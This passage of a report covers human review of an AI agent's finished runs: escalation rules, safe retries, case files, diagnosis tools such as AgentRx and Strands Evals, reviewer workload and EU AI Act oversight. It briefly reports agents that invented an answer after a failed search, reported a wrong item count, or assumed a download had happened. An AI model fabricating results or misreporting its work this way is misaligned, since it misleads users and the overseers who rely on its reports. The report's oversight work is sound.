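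| Correctable failure, such as a missing note | Hold | Retry the missing part once, then evaluate again | The clerk, the same day, if the retry fails |
| Harmful failure, such as a change to the wrong booking | Hold, and stop the agent from starting similar tasks | A person undoes what they can | The owner of the affected records, within minutes |
| Abstention | Hold | Run another check if one could supply the missing evidence | Someone who can see that evidence, before anyone needs the result |
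| No verdict because the evaluator crashed | Hold | Rerun the evaluator, not the agent | After a second crash, an engineer for the evaluator and a reviewer for the run |

A person should undo a harmful change, because an agent that picked the wrong record once may do so again. An automatic reversal could also overwrite an edit that a colleague has made since. If the agent worked on a copy, software can safely discard the copy.

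When the evaluator crashes, someone has to repair it and also check whether the booking is right. Crashes tend to come in groups. If a redesigned portal page breaks the evaluator, every run that day will lack a verdict, and the operator should pause the agent until the evaluator works again.

If the agent correctly handed the task over, the run should go straight to the person who can finish it rather than into the queue of failed runs.

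The deadline for each case depends on when the mistake will start to cause harm. For a booking on Tuesday, the deadline might be Monday afternoon. AWS recommends that an unanswered approval request go to a second reviewer or to management before the system blocks the action by default. After a run, it may be too late to block anything, so the operator needs a different default. If nobody can tell which day Ms Okafor's booking is for, the safest choice may be to reserve both days until someone answers.

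### Retrying without repeating an action

Suppose the agent moved the booking and sent Ms Okafor a confirmation, but failed to add the note. If it retries the whole instruction, she may get a second confirmation. A safer retry has four steps:

1. Read the current state of the system to find out which changes have already taken effect.
2. Give the agent a new instruction that covers only what is missing.
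3. Start the retry only if something is different this time. For example, the portal may be back up, or the agent may now know that the note was too long.
4. Evaluate the result against the original rubric, using the copy of the bookings from before the first attempt, so that duplicates from either attempt show up.

Payments are harder because if the connection drops just after the agent presses Pay, the payment may or may not have gone through. Many payment services accept an idempotency key, a unique number sent with each request. If a second request carries the same number, the service returns the first result instead of paying again. This works only if the retry reuses the number, so the operator's software, not the agent, should create and store it. If a portal has no such feature, the only thing to check is the payment history. A missing entry may just mean that the payment hasn't appeared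 yet, so the run should go to a person.

One automatic retry is a reasonable starting limit, and the operator should count retries across the whole task. If a workflow can restart a run three times and the evaluator can send each result back three times, one instruction could lead to nine or more runs. A limit on total time and cost stops loops that a retry count misses. Retries should also stop as soon as the same criterion fails twice for the same reason.

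False alarms are another reason to keep the retry limit low. If the evaluator wrongly fails a completed task, repeating the task can turn a good run into a bad one, as the 2024 experiments with a retry loop showed. It is safest to retry automatically only when stored data confirms the failure, for example when the notes field in the portal's database is empty.

### What the reviewer needs

According to AWS, review becomes a formality if people see only the proposed action, without the reasoning, the data behind it or the possible consequences. That advice is about approving actions beforehand. A person who receives a finished run also needs to know what the agent has already changed. For the missing note, the case file could look like this:

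| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Move Ms Okafor's booking from Tuesday to Thursday and note that she needs step-free access |
| Failed criterion | The booking carries the note about step-free access |
| Evidence | The saved booking, read at 10:02, with an empty notes field |
| First wrong step | Step 14, where the agent took a "success" message as proof that the portal had stored the note |
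| Already changed | The booking is on Thursday, and Ms Okafor has received a confirmation |
| Available actions | Add a shorter note, let the agent retry the note, move the booking back, mark a false alarm, ask a colleague |

The list of changes should come from the system, not from the agent's final message. It should also have a timestamp, because someone may have edited the booking since. The evidence should open at the relevant screenshot or record, with the full recording one click away. The reviewer must have permission to carry out the listed actions, or the case will only move to another queue.

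AWS advises operators to save the full context before they notify the reviewer, and to show it in the same secure interface where the reviewer decides. The system should then log who decided, what they decided, when the notification went out and when the answer came. Operators can later use these times to help judge whether reviewers are coping with the load.

### Finding the first wrong step

The first wrong step is the hardest part of the file to fill in automatically. A long run can contain many errors, some of which the agent corrected and some of which followed from an earlier mistake. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft system for diagnosing failed runs, looks for the "critical failure", the earliest error from which the agent does not recover. If the agent opens the wrong booking, notices and goes back, that error is not the critical failure.

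AgentRx works in five steps:

1. It converts the recording into a common format.
2. A model writes constraints that the run should satisfy, based on the tools' specifications, the operator's policy if there is one, and the run itself.
3. Each constraint has a condition that determines when it applies. Ordinary code checks exact constraints, and a model checks those that depend on meaning.
4. The system logs every violation with its step number and the evidence.
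5. An LLM judge reads the run, the log and a checklist of nine failure types, then names the critical step and its type. The judge can disregard a violation if the context explains it.

In one example, a shop's agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx wrote a constraint that counted the options in the tool's response and found that the agent's number was wrong.

The test set contains 170 failed runs. Three annotators marked every error in a run, then picked the critical one. On 30 runs that all three labelled, agreement between pairs of annotators averaged a kappa of 0.89. The table compares how often AgentRx and a plain LLM judge, both using GPT-5, found the exact step of the critical error.

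| Type of run | Runs | Median steps | Plain judge | AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 39 | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud-service incidents | 42 | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Web and file tasks | 44 | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed tasks from two older collections | 45 | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The score on cloud incidents is high partly because they are short, and a random guess among three steps is right a third of the time. The AgentRx column also shows the best of several settings for each type of run. For cloud incidents, that setting used the checklist without constraints. An operator who must choose one setting in advance should expect slightly lower figures.

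Barke and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 75% over an older method that they adapted to this task. Compared with the plain judge, the gains are 2 to 13 percentage points. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents*, which describes an earlier version with 115 runs, reports a gain of 23.6 points over simple prompting.

On the web and file tasks, which are the closest to a browser agent's work, AgentRx picked the wrong step in almost two-thirds of runs. On average, its answer was 14 steps from the right one, compared with 22.5 for the plain judge. That is good enough to suggest where a reviewer might start reading, but the case file should label it as a suggestion. In one run, an agent wrongly assumed that it had downloaded a PDF and planned its remaining steps around the file. AgentRx picked a safety block at step 51, which was a later consequence of that mistake.

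A more serious problem is that Barke and colleagues tested AgentRx on runs that people already knew had failed, whereas most of an evaluator's flags may be false alarms. Its judge is allowed to answer "inconclusive", but when they ran AgentRx on 1,022 recordings from another collection, it named a critical step in every one. A good run could therefore reach the reviewer with a convincing account of a mistake that never happened. Before showing these diagnoses to reviewers, an operator should test AgentRx on some good runs that the evaluator has flagged.

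The cost is modest. One of the cheaper settings costs about $0.18 per run, compared with $0.05 for the plain judge, so diagnosing 371 runs would cost about $67.

#### The detectors in Strands Evals

Strands Evals, an open-source toolkit from AWS, also looks for errors inside a run, but it lists all of them instead of choosing one. According to Strands Agents' *Failure Detection*, a model compares each recorded step with more than 20 types of failure. For each match, it returns the step, the type, a confidence score and the evidence. The operator can keep only the matches above 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9 confidence.

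A second stage works out which errors caused the others. AWS's *AI Agent Failure Detection and Root Cause Analysis with Strands Evals* describes an agent that was supposed to research the energy needs of AI. It called a search tool without a required setting, and the search failed. It then wrote a detailed answer from "general knowledge" and changed the subject to marine biology. The analysis labelled the failed search the primary failure and recommended a clearer tool description. It labelled the invented answer secondary and recommended instructing the agent to admit when a search has failed.

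A reviewer can use the primary failure much as they would use AgentRx's critical step. The recommended repairs are more useful to the agent's developer, since the clerk can't rewrite a tool description. AWS claims the detectors cut diagnosis from hours to minutes, but neither its post nor the documentation gives accuracy figures. The confidence scores come from the model itself, so an operator should check the thresholds against labelled runs.

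Such detectors work best after an evaluator has judged the outcome. Strands Agents' *Detectors* recommends this order, and the toolkit can run the diagnosis only on failed cases. *AgentFixer* (Mulian, Galanti and colleagues, 2026), which describes a validation system from IBM, warns that detectors may flag more than 80% of model calls in complex workflows. A person who received all those flags would learn very little about whether the customer's booking was correct.

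### How many people the queue needs

In the example of a day with 1,000 runs, the evaluator flagged 371, of which 92 were real failures. At three minutes each, reviewing all 371 takes about 18.5 hours. If a reviewer can concentrate for six hours a day, the operator needs just over three reviewers. Checking 80 of the passed runs would add four hours.

Both numbers in this calculation are uncertain. Across the plausible range of false-alarm rates for the evaluator, review would take 9 to 30 hours a day. Three minutes per run is also optimistic without a good case file. Barke and colleagues' annotators spent 20 to 24 minutes on each run, and at that pace 371 runs would take around 136 hours. But they had to mark every error, and a clerk who only compares a saved booking with the instruction can work much faster. The operator should time a few dozen real reviews before hiring anyone.

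The table shows how other arrangements would change the load. The second row is a made-up example in which a more lenient threshold halves the false alarms and doubles the missed failures. The last two rows add WebJudge on o4-mini as a second evaluator, with the error rates used earlier, and assume the two evaluators' errors are unrelated.

| Who sees what | Reviews a day | Hours | Failures that pass |
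|---|---|---|---|
| People see every flag | 371 | 18.5 | 8 |
| People see every flag, with a more lenient threshold | 224 | 11.2 | 16 |
| People see only runs that both evaluators flag | 89 | 4.4 | 45 |
| People see runs that either evaluator flags | 450 | 22.5 | 3 |

Requiring both evaluators to agree saves the most time, but 45 of the day's 100 failures get through. The lenient threshold saves 55 minutes of review for each additional failure that gets through, compared with 23 minutes when both evaluators must agree. Real evaluators share some of their errors, so adding a second one would probably change both the review load and the number of missed failures less than the table shows.

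A better use of a second check is to collect evidence the first evaluator lacked. If the evaluator flagged a run because no screenshot showed the saved date, a database query can show whether the date was saved.

Sorting the queue by severity makes better use of limited time, though it doesn't reduce the work. One person can review 160 cases in eight hours. In random order, those would include only about 40 of the 92 real failures. If payments and messages to customers come first, the failures left at the end of the day will mostly be minor.

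The order in which a person reviews runs should depend on what the agent did rather than on the name of the task, because an agent with a harmless task may have sent a message that nobody asked for. As with approvals, fixed rules are safer than a model for setting this order. If the queue is sorted, reviewers may never reach the bottom. Moving minor cases to the top after a maximum waiting time prevents this.

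Mulian and colleagues group failures by type as well as severity, so that recurring problems stand out. If 40 runs fail on the same criterion after a portal update, a reviewer can read a few of them closely and probably find one cause. One of the unread runs may have failed for a different reason, so the reviewer should correct the cause and rerun the evaluator on the whole group before closing it.

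### Reviewers who agree too readily

A reviewer who wrongly believes the agent's report will clear a real failure, and one who wrongly believes the evaluator's flag may change a booking that was already right. When Rosset and colleagues' annotators changed a label after seeing the verifier's verdict, they nearly always moved towards that verdict, which is a good reason to let reviewers look at the evidence before they see the verdict.

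A reviewer can press a button marked "Agree" without reading anything. If the form instead asks which day the saved booking is for, the reviewer has to look at the booking, and software can then compare the answer with the instruction.

Alert fatigue is a different problem, in which people stop paying attention because most alerts are false alarms. On the example day, a reviewer who cleared every flag without opening it would be right three times out of four. As the agent improves, a smaller share of the flags are real failures, but the number of flags hardly falls. With only 20 failures in 1,000 runs, the same evaluator would still flag about 322 runs, so an improvement in the agent is a reason to review the threshold.

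AWS recommends watching workflow figures for signs of reviewer fatigue. Review times that shrink during a shift or a reviewer who clears nearly everything are worth investigating, though an experienced reviewer may just be fast. A more direct test is to mix in old cases with known answers, both good and failed, and count how many each reviewer gets right. Reviewers must not be able to change live records through these cases. The results can also show whether people do better with shorter shifts or smaller queues.

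### How production teams use human checks

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners between April and November 2025. They received 306 survey responses and focused on the 86 that described agents in production or pilot use. (This is not the Pan who studied automatic evaluators in 2024.)

Only 31 respondents answered the question about evaluation. Of these, 74% (23 systems) had people check the agent's work and 52% used LLM judges. Many did both. Teams probably differed in what they counted as a human check, because the category covers both experts who test an agent during development and those who check its work in use.

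Every interviewed team that used an LLM judge, including one working on insurance approvals for medical treatment, combined it with human review. The judge gave each response a confidence score. Experts reviewed the low-confidence responses, and people also checked a random sample of the high-confidence ones. This process is close to the one this report covers, but the interviews don't include the thresholds, the sample sizes or the number of errors that reviewers found.

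Most teams also had time for such checks. Two-thirds of the surveyed systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had agents that could work in the background. Agents like these can often hold a doubtful result for a reviewer, but a voice agent that has to answer a caller immediately can't.

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues recruited participants partly through their own professional networks, and most of the teams they interviewed were in the Americas. Their results describe how some successful teams worked in 2025, before the current generation of models.

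The study describes what teams do but does not measure whether escalation reduced harm. AWS's guidance includes no such measurements either. They are difficult to get. The insurance team, for example, may learn of a mistake only when a patient's approval is delayed or someone loses money.

An operator can collect some of this evidence itself. For each confirmed failure, the reviewer can record whether the correction came before anyone relied on the result. For low-stakes tasks, the operator could send a random half of the flagged runs for immediate review and the rest at the end of the day, then compare complaints and repair costs. This would measure the benefit of fast review while still having a person check every flagged run.

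### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Human oversight will be a legal requirement for some agents. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as quoted in INNOQ's *Article 14*, requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. It also requires that the people assigned to oversight can understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor its operation, notice when something goes wrong, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. INNOQ's summary adds that people must be able to intervene and override the system.

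These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the general date of application, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, changed the timetable. The rules for high-risk systems listed in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes these as stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The rules for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates apply from 2 August 2028.

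An agent that moves appointments at a sports centre is unlikely to count as high-risk, while one that ranks job applicants probably would. A queue of the second agent's finished runs would help people notice mistakes, but it would probably not be enough on its own, because reviewers couldn't intervene before the agent rejected an applicant.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. This objection is persuasive for review queues, because a provider can warn a reviewer about the bias, but the company that uses the agent decides whether that reviewer gets 50 or 300 cases a day.

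### Returning the decision to the criteria and the test set

After fixing Ms Okafor's booking, the reviewer should also record why the case reached the queue, to help improve later runs. If the agent failed, its developer needs to know which step first went wrong. If the run was good, someone should find the criterion that rejected it. If the run caused harm that no criterion covered, the evaluator needs a new one. If the reviewer can't tell what happened, the operator may need to keep more evidence.

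Some runs fail because the instruction was incomplete. In a third of the failed customer-service runs that Barke and colleagues studied, the critical problem was that the agent lacked information it needed from the user. If reviewers see many such cases, the request form probably needs another field.

One reviewer's decision should not be enough to change a criterion. A second person can check the proposed wording, and the operator can then test the old and new wording on the runs already labelled. Suppose reviewers complain that the evaluator rejects notes that say "no stairs" instead of "step-free access". Accepting any note about access would remove those false alarms, but it might also pass a note that says only "access discussed". The test will reveal this only if the labelled runs include such a failure, so the team should add one if it is missing.

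Reviewers may also want to silence a recurring alert. AWS's advice on standing approvals applies here too, so each exception should cover one specific pattern, and the operator should be able to audit and withdraw it. An exception for one harmless pop-up on one portal page is reasonable, but an exception for every flag from that portal would hide real failures.

Several of the teams that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed built their test sets gradually. They began with a set of questions and trusted answers, collected users' interactions, and added more cases after expert review. An operator can do the same with escalated runs, but should keep them separate from the random sample used to measure error rates, because the evaluator chose them. Escalated runs are best used to improve the rubric and to check that old mistakes have not returned. When a random sample includes a failure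 that the evaluator missed, the operator should count it towards the error rate and then add it to the test set, because the people who write the rubric can learn something from it that they could not learn from the escalated runs.
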